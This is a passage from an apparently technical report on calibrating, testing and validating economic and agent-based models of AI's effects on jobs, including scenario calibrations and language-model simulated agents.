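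The rows for Canada and the new model are the most favourable, and in both cases the model's builders ran the test. The two 38-country rows use the single-run scoring, so their figures are comparable with each other but not with the rest. An autoregression predicted the next quarter's household consumption more accurately than every model in the table except the newest.

### The British lockdown forecast

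An autoregression is hard to beat in ordinary years because the next quarter usually resembles the last. The British forecast mentioned earlier, which Anton Pichler, Marco Pangallo and colleagues published in May 2020, was a different kind of test because that spring did not resemble the quarter before it. Nobody could have overfitted a model to earlier lockdowns, because the data contained no comparable ones.

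*Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (2022) describes a model that divides the British economy into 55 industries and advances one day at a time. Each industry has available workers, a stock of each input and a list of customers. When the government closes an industry, its suppliers lose orders at once. Its customers carry on until their stocks run out, and then cut production only if the missing input is essential. For example, a steelworks stops without iron ore, but it can run for a long time without management consultants.

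The team measured most of what drives this process. Official surveys showed how many days of stock each industry held, and government rules showed which industries had to close. To identify indispensable inputs, the team had industry analysts rate every input of every industry.

The team forecast a 21.5% fall, which was much closer to the actual 22.1% than the 16.6% median forecast from other institutions and financial firms or the Bank of England's 30%. With forecasts spread that widely, one was likely to come close by luck, and a total can be right because errors in different industries cancel. But the team also reports accurate forecasts for individual industries, which makes luck less likely. The result depended heavily on the stocks and on which inputs were indispensable. If every industry had needed all of its inputs, the simulated economy would have shrunk much further. So the forecast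 tested these measurements, but it's only one forecast.

### What these tests leave out

Tests on data from 2010 to 2019 can't show whether a model handles a sudden change in what machines can do, because no such change happened in those years. The Austrian-type model could not have represented such a change anyway. As Di Domenico and colleagues point out, it holds population and productivity constant, and its firms invest only enough to replace worn-out equipment. Households divide their spending between goods in fixed proportions, regardless of prices. Each industry needs a fixed amount of labour for every unit it produces, so a firm can't replace workers with machines.

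Some of the model's rules are plainly wrong, but this didn't show in its three-year forecasts. When Di Domenico and colleagues ran the model for fifty years, losses on bad loans accumulated until the simulated bank's capital was negative. The economy still grew, because firms that couldn't borrow were allowed to overdraw their accounts. Wages rose with expected inflation regardless of unemployment, so real wages did not grow faster even when the simulated Austria ran out of workers. By the same rule, mass unemployment caused by AI would not push down the real wages of people who still had jobs. Whether it would in reality is one of the main things people want to learn from such a model. Yet the wage rule barely harms a forecast of next quarter's GDP, so the error doesn't show in the model's forecasting record.

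Adding an AI sector to this model, with almost any rules, would barely change its errors for 2010 to 2019, because there was so little AI in those years. A good record in the 2010s would then make the new sector seem more credible than it should.

The lockdown forecast comes closer, since it concerned a large shock that hit some industries much harder than others. But it covered only a few months, so the team could safely assume that each industry's mix of inputs stayed the same. Automation changes that mix, and over several years firms redesign their work, workers retrain and new companies appear.

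A more relevant test would hold back an earlier episode of automation. For example, a modeller could set the parameters using data from before 1990, simulate the spread of industrial robots across American regions, and compare the simulated job losses with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate. This would work only if the modeller had not already used that estimate as a target. Few such episodes are well documented, and each one used for calibration leaves one fewer for testing.

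## Parameters that matter only once AI is widespread

The parameters that describe what widespread AI does to jobs had no effect on past data, so past data can't determine them. Suppose AI raises the monthly job-loss rate in proportion to its use, so that in the two-parameter labour market the rate becomes

s + dA

Here A is the share of work done with AI, and *d* sets how strongly its use adds to job losses. Before AI, A was zero, so dA was zero and every value of *d* fits the historical data equally well. With the usual rates, 1% of workers lost their jobs each month and unemployment was 4%. If A reaches 0.5 while the job-finding rate *f* stays at 24%, a *d* of 0.01 raises the job-loss rate to 1.5% and unemployment settles at 5.9%. With a *d* of 0.04, the job-loss rate rises to 3% and unemployment to 11.1%.

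No estimation method gets around this. If *d* enters a model only through dA, and A was zero throughout the sample, every simulated moment is the same for all values of *d*. One column of G, the table of derivatives used earlier, is then all zeros, G'WG has no inverse, and the simulated method of moments gives no estimate of *d*. The likelihood doesn't depend on *d* either. A Bayesian whose prior treats *d* as independent of the other parameters therefore ends up with

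p(d | data) = p(d)

so the posterior is the prior. A sloppy direction becomes clearer with enough extra data, but another thousand years of pre-AI statistics would add nothing about *d*.

Published models contain parameters of this kind. In the equilibrium model of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, equipment depreciates at a rate of 0.06 + 0.25a a year, where *a* is the intensity of automation. The 0.06 is ordinary depreciation, and the 0.25 sets how fast automation makes existing equipment obsolete, so it has no effect when *a* is zero. Another parameter determines whether automation makes it harder or easier for low-skilled workers to move into skilled work. The baseline assumes harder, and reversing that assumption substantially raises output, consumption and capital at the same intensity of automation. The paper calls these scenario parameters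 because the modeller chooses their values.

A is no longer zero. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put AI's reach in mid-2026 at 14% of tasks in the American economy and assume that people use it for a tenth of the instances of those tasks, which makes A about 0.014. At that level, *d* = 0.01 raises the monthly job-loss rate from 1% to 1.014%, and *d* = 0.04 raises it to 1.056%. A survey of 10,000 workers measures the rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Separating the two values of *d* by two standard errors would take more than 200,000 workers, even if nothing else changed the job-loss rate. A mild economic slowdown changes it by much more than the gap between 1.014% and 1.056%. If A were ten times larger, a survey of 10,000 workers would separate the two values by about four standard errors.

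Estimates from early AI use also have to be extrapolated to much heavier use, and the result depends on how job losses rise with A. Suppose the job-loss rate is 1.2% when A is 0.1. If job losses rise in proportion to A, unemployment at A = 0.5 will be 7.7%. If they rise with the square of A, it will be 20%. Both curves fit the same two observations. Extrapolation is harder in agent-based models because some, such as Mark-0, can change regime abruptly when a parameter crosses a threshold.

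### When people change their rules

The Lucas critique warns that rules fitted to old behaviour can stop working, and it concerns parameters that the data did determine. The example held *f* at 24%, which a household survey can measure well. But if so many people are looking for work that *f* halves to 12%, unemployment with *d* = 0.04 is 20%. If people instead accept worse-paid jobs and *f* rises to 36%, unemployment is 7.7%. Lucas wrote, in a passage that Marcellino and Salmon quote, that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". He was writing about government policy, but cheap machine labour changes people's circumstances at least as much.

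Equilibrium modellers assume that tastes and technology stay fixed, and recalculate people's best choices when conditions change. Agent-based modellers can measure people's decision rules directly, from surveys or payroll records, instead of inferring them from aggregate statistics.

Wages are a good test of this response, because economists have measured how people set them. Korinek and colleagues need a number for how slowly pay falls when demand for a group of workers drops. Evidence on people who keep their jobs suggests that about 90% of the adjustment is still to come after a year. Pay cuts are rare, and most employers reset base pay about once a year. But newly hired workers' pay moves almost one for one with productivity. The team chose 50%, arguing that the measured rigidity gives way in large shocks, as it did when pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. In their most extreme scenario,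 using 90% instead would raise unemployment among office and professional workers from 17.9% to 24.0%.

Another response is to let the rules adapt, as in the Austrian model, where firms and households re-estimate their forecasts every quarter. But adaptive rules have parameters too, and these are hard to estimate from calm periods. Suppose workers predict the job-loss rate by averaging past months, and the rate has always been 1%. Workers who remember one year and workers who remember fifteen all predict 1%. If the rate then jumps to 3% for a year, the first group predicts 3% and the second 1.13%, and they will probably save and search very differently. The length of memory had no effect on past behaviour, which is the same problem as with *d*. Real job-loss rates do vary, so past recessions provide some evidence about memory, but only about how people respond to changes of that size.

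There is some evidence that the Lucas critique matters less than economists feared. *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?* by Roger Farmer (2002; not the agent-based modeller named earlier) starts from Favero and Hendry's finding that the data reject the critique, and develops a class of adaptive rules for forming expectations. If behaviour stayed stable through past policy changes, fixed or slowly adapting rules may be a fair approximation for modest changes. That evidence can't cover changes far outside past experience.

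Accounting rules, at least, don't change with behaviour. Fierro, in a thesis on agent-based macroeconomics, describes stock-flow consistency as a "necessary antidote to the Lucas critique". Balanced accounts rule out some futures, such as one in which firms keep earning profits that nobody pays. But they can't determine *d*, just as they didn't determine the AI owner's profit share in Wossnig's model.

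### A calibration, number by number

The model by Korinek and colleagues, who wrote the paper for a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, shows how much of a careful calibration rests on each kind of evidence. It is not agent-based. It has two groups of workers. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else is in the other group. Workers within a group are identical, except that some are unemployed. The model runs from 2024 to 2030 in monthly steps:

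1. The modeller sets how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, and how much it lowers the cost of each. In the middle scenario, the gain in the economy's productivity is roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3%, where 0.6 is labour's share of income.
2. Some of these tasks pass from workers to machines. Demand for capital rises, and so does what its owners earn.
3. Firms need fewer cognitive workers. Cognitive pay falls only gradually towards the level at which everyone would have a job, and firms lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage.
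4. Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but their search counts for less outside their own. Employers in the other group advertise new posts over several months.

Most of the parameters describing the labour market before AI are measured. In American survey data, 62.4% of workers are in cognitive occupations and 3.8% of the labour force is unemployed in normal times. The discount on searching outside one's own group is calculated from data on job changes. Among unemployed people who found work, 19% of those from cognitive jobs moved to other jobs, and 11% of those from other jobs moved to cognitive ones. Multiplying the two odds, 19/81 and 11/89, and taking the square root gives 0.17, so a cognitive worker looking for other kinds of work counts as about a sixth of a searcher there.

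Other parameter values come from earlier work, including the speed at which new ideas become harder to find. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is set at 0.5, following a study that relied on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and published estimates lie both below and above one. The responsiveness of the capital supply is set at half of a value from earlier work.

Seven quantities differ between the three scenarios, and their values under AI are all assumptions. Some values in the modest scenario match past data. For example, it assumes that new tasks will replace about half of the automated ones, as they did between 1987 and 2017. The team says that the search discount and the speed of posting vacancies can't be estimated precisely, because AI hasn't yet displaced many workers. They lower the discount in the other scenarios partly because some unemployed workers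 are already less likely to take jobs outside cognitive work. Managers and professionals do so only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for sales and office staff.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed values for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
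| Share of AI work done without a human | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing posts advertised each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
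| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The extreme scenario's assumption about hiring is more optimistic than the modest scenario's. Employers in the extreme scenario advertise missing posts five times as fast, which shortens unemployment. Pay for cognitive work in that scenario ends up 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other occupations ends up 33.6% higher.

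The three scenarios start from the same readings for mid-2026, and before then their GDP paths differ by only a few tenths of a percent. That is smaller than a plain autoregression's error of roughly 0.6% in forecasting Austrian GDP one quarter ahead. Korinek and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet rule out any of the three, and they attach no probabilities to them. The calibration data cover only the start of each path, so the rest depends on assumptions.

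### Two assumptions the scenarios share

Korinek and colleagues checked two further numbers that are the same in all three scenarios. One is the elasticity of capital supply, set at 3, which means that the stock of capital is 3% larger for every 1% rise in what capital earns. The study they drew on implies about 6, but for an economy that has decades to adjust. Five years of saving at historical rates would suggest a value below 3. They chose 3 because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors worldwide finance and which takes a year or two at most to build.

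The assumed elasticity of capital supply determines whether AI raises or lowers the average wage. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.2% below its path without AI if the elasticity is 1, 9.7% above if it is 3, and 30.1% above if capital is available without limit at the usual return. In the substantial scenario, the figures are −1.6%, 2.1% and 5.6%. Scarce capital earns more, which leaves less of the gain for wages. GDP rises in all of these runs, by 21% to 43% in the extreme scenario.

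The other parameter is the rigidity of cognitive wages. If pay adjusts at once, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario earn 42% less than they would without AI, and only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If 90% of the adjustment remains after a year, they earn 2.8% more than they would without AI, but 24.0% are unemployed. Wage rigidity existed long before AI, but its effect is small until AI is widespread, because cognitive wages hardly need to fall before then. Raising the remaining share from 50% to 90% adds 0.6 percentage points to total unemployment in the substantial scenario and 3.3 points in the extreme one.

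Here too, changing one assumption at a time understates their combined effect. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's reach, use and productivity gain with the extreme scenario's automation share, job search and lack of new tasks, and set the capital elasticity to 1. GDP is then 7.2% above the path without AI, but total labour income falls by 4.3% of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the economy's gains. All these parameter values are within the range the paper considers.

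### How quickly a measured starting point dates

Even the measured starting points may soon be out of date. The 14% figure for AI's reach comes from data on what people used Anthropic's Claude models for in late 2025. Since then, AI systems have become much better at one kind of paid work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name in October 2025. The benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% at launch and 16.1% by July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). By November it was 41.3%, the score that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the model of that name. The scenario paper appeared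 in September, between the last two scores.

Part of the earlier rise came from better testing conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% under changed conditions, in which each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50 or $150, and a second agent criticised its drafts. The score doesn't measure A either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do whole professions. Adoption can also lag far behind ability.

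The index also gives a small example of calibration failing on new cases. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its average score for four earlier models matched the human average of about 3%. The judge then scored the newer GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its agreement with the human average on weak models did not predict its errors on stronger ones.

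Korinek and colleagues could replace their mid-2026 reading of 14% with a newer measurement, but this alone would hardly change their results for 2030. They draw each path as a curve through that reading and an assumed 2030 value, so a higher starting point would change the path but not the value it reaches in 2030. To learn from the new measurement, they would also have to revise their assumptions about 2030.

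### Working with parameters nobody can estimate yet

New data on AI use will come first. The model's curves imply that AI's share of the economy's work will rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. The level is hard to measure, and Korinek and colleagues set usage at 10% partly by judgement, after a survey found 18% of firms using AI. Growth is easier to measure, because the same survey repeated a year later will have much the same errors. A rise of about a third over the year would point to the modest scenario, and a tripling to the extreme one. In *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing.

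Those readings will provide little information about *d*, the effect of a given amount of AI on jobs. Differences between occupations can help, because AI use is so uneven. How precisely *d* can be estimated depends on the average square of A. If A is 1.4% in every job, that average is about 0.0002. If the same total use is concentrated in 5% of jobs, where A is 28%, it is 20 times larger. The modeller can compare job losses in heavily exposed occupations with those elsewhere. This works only if employment in both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and it has the same blind spot as the comparison of areas with and without robots.

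Where no estimate is possible, bounds can still support a conclusion. In the two-parameter model, a modeller who is confident only that *d* lies between 0 and 0.04 can say that unemployment at A = 0.5 will be between 4% and 11.1%. Bounds are most useful when the effect has the same sign across the whole range. In the runs by Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls in all three scenarios, and in the two larger ones it falls at every capital elasticity they tried. The direction of the change in the average wage, however, depends on the elasticity. In the substantial scenario, their approximate formula puts the turning point at about 1.3. The argument over wages is then about whether capital responds more strongly than that, which economists can investigate before AI spreads.

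Modellers can also survey people's expectations and use the answers as a prior. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities, use, speed, autonomy, and the time a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. They converted the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question into parameter values and ran the model once per person, which preserves combinations of beliefs that averaging each answer separately would lose. Median GDP was 8.6% above the path without AI, with the middle half of respondents between 3% and 19%. Median unemployment was 4.6%, with the middle half between 4% and 6%.

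These ranges describe disagreement among the public and leave out much of the uncertainty about the economy. The team held wage rigidity, the capital elasticity, the number of new tasks and the speed of posting vacancies at the substantial scenario's values for every respondent. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, which field trials already contradict. Experts might give better-informed ranges, but they have no data on widespread AI either, so the forecast depends directly on the prior, whoever supplies it. If the prior for *d* stops at 0.04, unemployment at A = 0.5 can't exceed 11.1%, and if it stops at 0.10, the limit is 20%. A modeller should therefore publish the prior and the posterior side by side, so readers can see which parameter estimates the data changed.

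Results that depend on scenario parameters are best stated as conditionals, because the calibration can't support a forecast like "AI will raise unemployment to 4.6%." It can support the claim that unemployment would reach 4.6% by 2030 if AI did 12% of the economy's work, three quarters of it without a human, and the table's other assumptions held. Someone who expects AI to do 30% of the work can then see which number to change.

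The conditions include the model's structure as well as its parameters. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper, lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. In this model they nearly always shrink, because the elasticity of substitution is below one. When AI makes a worker 10% more productive at a task, customers buy more of the task, but by less than 10%, so fewer workers are needed. If the elasticity were above one and AI only assisted workers, cognitive employment would grow under the same equations. Korinek and colleagues say that estimates of this elasticity fall on both sides of one, but neither of the two robustness checks varies it.

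## Language models in place of written rules of behaviour

A rule that describes workers today may not describe them once AI is widespread, and some researchers instead describe each simulated person's situation in words and ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, what that person would do. In Lengnick's model, a written rule sets how fast unemployed people lower their wage demands. In the new kind of model, the program might give the language model a description of a 45-year-old bookkeeper who has been out of work for three months, including her savings and the job on offer, and use the answer as her decision on whether to take the job.

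### What the language model decides

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 American households month by month for 20 years. Every month the program sent GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, a description of each household's job, expected pay, taxes, savings and recent spending, along with prices and the interest rate. The model returned two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the household's willingness to work and one for the share of its money it would spend on essential goods. Ordinary rules handled the rest of the simulation, such as raising wages and prices when goods ran short.

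Starting ages and wages matched American figures for 2018. Simulated unemployment stayed mostly between 2% and 12%, and inflation stayed between -5% and 5% after the third year. Li and colleagues compared the results mainly with stylised facts, and the simulation reproduced two of them: wages rose more slowly when unemployment was high, and unemployment rose when growth slowed. Rules from Lengnick's model and from CATS did worse in the same economy, with inflation sometimes passing 20%. But the comparison put these older rules at a disadvantage, because they come from models with firms and EconAgent has none.

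EconAgent's lack of firms is a bigger problem for studying automation, because no employer can replace a worker with a machine. People count as unemployed in any month they don't choose to work. *AgentEconomist* (2026) adds firms, a bank, and a labour market that matches workers' skills to jobs.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 simulated workers short biographies and earning abilities that match American survey data. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose each worker's weekly hours and, acting as the government, set income-tax rates. The model's tax rates raised the study's measure of social welfare 93% above the level under actual American rates, while the best schedule from a systematic search raised it 114%.

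These gains exist only in the simulation. Karten and colleagues checked starting incomes against data, but not how workers changed their hours when taxes changed, which the gains depend on. Some prompts told the simulated workers that cutting their hours had made them worse off and that they should work more. The workers were therefore trying to maximise a formula that still had parameters, such as how much people dislike long hours.

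Both models are small because every decision takes a separate query. Querying once a month for each of America's 151 million workers would take 36 billion queries over 20 years. AgentTorch, a software framework for simulating millions of agents, instead sorts people into types, queries the language model several times for each type, and draws each person's action from the answers, as *Large Population Models* (2025) explains. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) acknowledges that grouping people by type may miss differences between individuals.

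*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) tested this shortcut on a reproduction of AgentTorch's simulation of COVID-19 in New York. Grouping people into types worked for modelling how they react to information that everyone shares. But infections pass between particular contacts, and a simplified model in which everyone mixes evenly overstated the peak. Job search involves both shared information and local contacts, since a clerk may follow national news about AI but apply for vacancies in her own town.

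*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) applies AgentTorch to AI and work. It represents 151 million American workers by occupation, county and skills, and catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools using the same list of skills. The index is the wage value of the skills that these tools can perform, which comes to 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. Computing and technology jobs account for 2.2 percentage points of that share.

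The index measures how exposed skills are to AI, so a tool that can do part of an analyst's work counts towards it even if no firm buys the tool. Chopra and colleagues say it doesn't predict job losses, the timing of adoption, or net effects on employment. The published figures don't depend on simulated decisions, because the index is a weighted sum over skills. The team left simulations of adoption to later work.

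They made two comparisons with data. In the first, 85% of common career moves were between occupations with very similar skill lists, which suggests that the lists describe jobs well. In the second, they sorted states into three groups by how much people there use Anthropic's Claude, and again by exposure. The two groupings matched for 69% of states, compared with about 37% by chance. But this test used only the 2.2% for technology jobs, so it provides little evidence about the other 9.5 points.

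### The case for asking a language model

A language model could reduce the number of parameters a modeller has to guess. Lengnick's small economy needs more than fifteen such parameters. Li and colleagues' EconAgent has no parameter for how taxes affect willingness to work, yet the previous month's tax had a statistically significant effect on that willingness for 60 of the 100 households. The simulation also produced plausible unemployment rates without any fine-tuning of the language model.

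A language model can also respond to situations without precedent. If clerical work disappeared, Lengnick's wage rule would be of little use, but a modeller could still ask a language model what an unemployed clerk would do next. Its training text includes many accounts of people making hard choices, which provide evidence about behaviour that economic statistics lack. If its answers were close to what people do, they could replace the parameters that past data can't determine. The answers have less need to match human behaviour when the language model plays an AI job applicant, but most simulated workers are supposed to be people.

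### Parameters in the prompt

Replacing written rules with a language model moves many of the parameters into the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. EconAgent's prompt tells simulated people who didn't work the previous month that they "became unemployed", which Li and colleagues say makes them more inclined to work. When the team removed the personal and economic details from the prompts, unemployment became implausibly steady. *Shachi* (2025) reports that EconAgent's economy behaved differently when other language models made the decisions.

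Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much the format of a prompt can change agents' behaviour. Their agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers described the same self-interested character in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by one point.

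Much smaller shifts would matter in a labour market. Suppose 30% of unemployed people get a job offer each month, and the language model accepts 80% of the offers. The job-finding rate is then 24%. With the usual job-loss rate of 1%, unemployment is 4%. If a reworded prompt cut acceptance to 40%, unemployment would rise to 7.7%. A modeller can put a confidence interval around a measured job-finding rate but not around a paragraph of text. The best available check is to try many wordings and several models and report the spread. A modeller who instead rewords the prompt until the output looks right will overfit, just as one who keeps rewriting rules does.

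Few modellers had run such checks when *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations with language-model agents, most of them social rather than economic. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as judging whether the behaviour seemed believable, and in some, another language model made that judgement. Most studies drew conclusions from a single run, and none included an adequate sensitivity analysis. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this partly to the cost of running the models.

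Language models also tend to make simulated people too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews that found simulated people drift towards an "average persona" and, in most studies, vary less than real people. In the earlier example, where half of the unemployed found work quickly and half slowly, 41% had been out of work for more than six months. If a language model gave everyone the average job-finding rate of 24%, that share would be 19%, and the results would no longer show the workers with the worst prospects.

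### Tests on history the model has already seen

Li and colleagues also tested EconAgent on the pandemic by adding a sentence to every prompt for March 2020 onwards, saying that the government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Simulated unemployment jumped, as real unemployment did. But GPT-3.5 was trained on text that included accounts of that spring, so it may have been repeating what happened instead of predicting how a household would react. The team that forecast Britain's lockdown losses in May 2020 had no such accounts to use.

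This contamination affects any test on well-known history. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu's finding that language models often reproduce past economic figures almost word for word, even when identifying details are hidden or the model is told to ignore later events. The test proposed earlier, which compares simulated job losses from robots with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, would have the same flaw, because their paper is probably in the training text.

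One remedy is to record predictions before the real figures exist, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) recommends. This takes time, and *Fake Date Tests* (2026) points out that few economic figures have appeared since the release of any given model. Another remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on the accuracy that remains without leakage. These models are still weak, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports versions that approach ordinary models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's best.

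Mass automation has no past outcome for a language model to repeat, but people have written predictions, opinion columns and novels about it for decades. A simulated worker's reaction may reflect that writing rather than what workers would do. In Bayesian terms, the training text then acts as the prior for behaviour under AI, and the modeller can't publish that text for readers to inspect.

### Correcting the answers with human data

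Modellers can also collect some real decisions and use them to correct the language model's answers. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team that worked on neural estimation) tested this in two experiments. In the first, survey respondents chose between shops with different delivery terms, which let the researchers estimate how much customers valued each term. The researchers kept the answers of 10% of the respondents and had a language model answer for the rest.

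Estimates from the language model's raw answers were slightly less accurate than estimates from the 10% alone, with an error 0.11 higher on the study's measure. The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to the 10% to predict a person's choice from the options and the language model's answer. Estimates corrected this way were much more accurate, with an error about 16.6 lower than from the 10% alone. The test covered a single product.

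The survey also casts doubt on using biographies to make simulated people differ. The language model picked the same option as the real respondent 42.8% of the time when it had no information about her, and 42.4% when the prompt included details such as age and education. Giving it her earlier choices raised this to 52.4%.

In the second experiment, changing the delivery options for real online shoppers in some American regions cut the share of orders with same-day delivery by 0.6 percentage points. When a language model simulated the customers, its uncorrected answers showed a fall of about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers then fitted two corrections using human data from a tenth of the regions and tested them on the rest.

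| Source of the estimate | Effect on same-day share, in basis points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Human data, all regions | −60 ± 8 |
| Human data, the tenth of regions used for fitting | −57 ± 27 |
| Language model, with weights on simulated customers | −65 ± 10 |
| Language model, with a neural network that predicts each choice | −39 ± 9 |

The weighted version came close to the full experiment's result. Human data from a tenth of the regions had already given nearly the right figure, so the language model's main contribution was a narrower interval. The neural network's interval was just as narrow but excluded the true effect. As Zhang and colleagues note, these intervals don't account for errors in the form of the correction, and only the full human experiment showed which version was right.

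Predicting later behaviour from earlier behaviour went worse. With human data from the first day only, the corrected estimate was −24, with a 95% interval from −26 to −22. The first day's human data alone gave −17, with an interval from −43 to +9. Neither interval included the correct value, −60, but the corrected one was much narrower, which made a wrong estimate look precise. Forecasts about AI also extend past behaviour into the future, and no tenth of the country has yet been through mass automation to provide data for the correction.

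### Matching the population and matching its behaviour

The simulated workforce in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* matches China's census by age and starts with occupations and average wages close to official figures. Each year, a language model decides whether each employed worker trains, changes occupation, stays put or leaves work. Rules turn each decision into a change in pay, such as a 21% rise for successful training. After five years, the best-paid tenth earn 7.66 times as much as the worst-paid tenth, up from 5.27 times.

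The result depends on these decisions, but the researchers didn't compare them with those of real Chinese workers. Three other language models, starting from the same population, gave ratios between 8.78 and 9.82. In 30 repeated runs, the average ratio was 7.31 with AI and 6.40 without it, so more than half of the increase occurred without AI. When the program chose actions at random, AI made no clear difference (5.68 with it and 5.77 without).

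One of the written rules is also doubtful. In the simulation, the number of workers in occupations highly exposed to AI falls from 180 to 1 in five years. The researchers took an estimate that AI could replace about 54% of Chinese jobs over the coming decades, and used that figure as the yearly chance that a highly exposed worker changes occupation or leaves work. This rule alone would leave about 4 of the 180 after five years. If the 54% were spread over 20 years, the chance would be about 3.8% a year, and about 148 would remain after five years. The researchers describe their results as evidence about mechanisms, not as validated forecasts.

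Comparing the simulated decisions with records of how often workers change occupation would test behaviour directly. *Economic World Model* (2026) includes a similar test. It learns how households respond to economic conditions from repeated interviews in an American spending survey between 2014 and 2018, and reserves the interviews from 2020 to 2024 for testing. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests how well language models predict household behaviour. Surveys like these can show whether simulated people respond to a pay cut as real people do, but they include few people whose whole occupation has disappeared.

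## Claims about lost jobs

A forecast of job losses from AI combines claims about which occupations AI can take over, how long displaced workers need to find other work, and how many jobs remain once firms and customers have adjusted. Suppose AI removes 5 million jobs a year in a labour force of 150 million, and each displaced worker needs six months to find a new one. If new jobs replace all the old ones, about 2.5 million displaced people are out of work at any time, or 1.7% of the labour force. If nothing replaces them, the total reaches 15 million after three years, or 10%. A modeller who gets the first two claims right but the third wrong can therefore misjudge unemployment by a factor of six.

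### A labour market of 464 occupations

The model of moves between occupations mentioned earlier comes from del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*. Its agents are 1.5 million workers, about a hundredth of the American labour force, spread over 464 occupations. Each step of the simulation covers 6.75 weeks:

1. Every employed person has a 1.6% chance of losing her job. If an occupation has more jobs, filled and vacant, than employers want, they dismiss extra workers.
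2. Employers open vacancies equal to 1.2% of the occupation's workforce, and more if it has fewer jobs than they want.
3. Each unemployed person sends one application. Her chance of applying to an occupation is proportional to its vacancies multiplied by a weight, which is larger the more often people from her occupation have moved there.
4. Each vacancy with applicants hires one of them at random. The other applicants stay unemployed, and vacancies without applicants stay open.

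Suppose an unemployed bookkeeper can choose between 100 vacancies in bookkeeping (weight 0.55), 300 in payroll work (0.30) and 600 in childcare (0.15). Multiplying vacancies by weight gives 55, 90 and 90, so she has a 23% chance of applying for a bookkeeping job and a 38% chance of applying for a job in each of the other two fields. People can also stay unemployed because several of them happen to apply for the same vacancy. If 100 people each apply at random to one of 100 vacancies, about 63 vacancies receive at least one application, so about 37 people stay unemployed and 37 vacancies stay unfilled.

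Automation enters as a change in the number of jobs employers want in each occupation. The main scenario uses scores by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who asked experts whether 70 occupations could be automated and trained an algorithm to extend the answers to 702. A score is the probability that computers could technically do the occupation's work. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat it as the share of the occupation's working hours that disappears, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They then divide the remaining hours equally among all workers:

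new jobs in occupation *i* = e_i (1 − p_i) × L / Σ e_k (1 − p_k)

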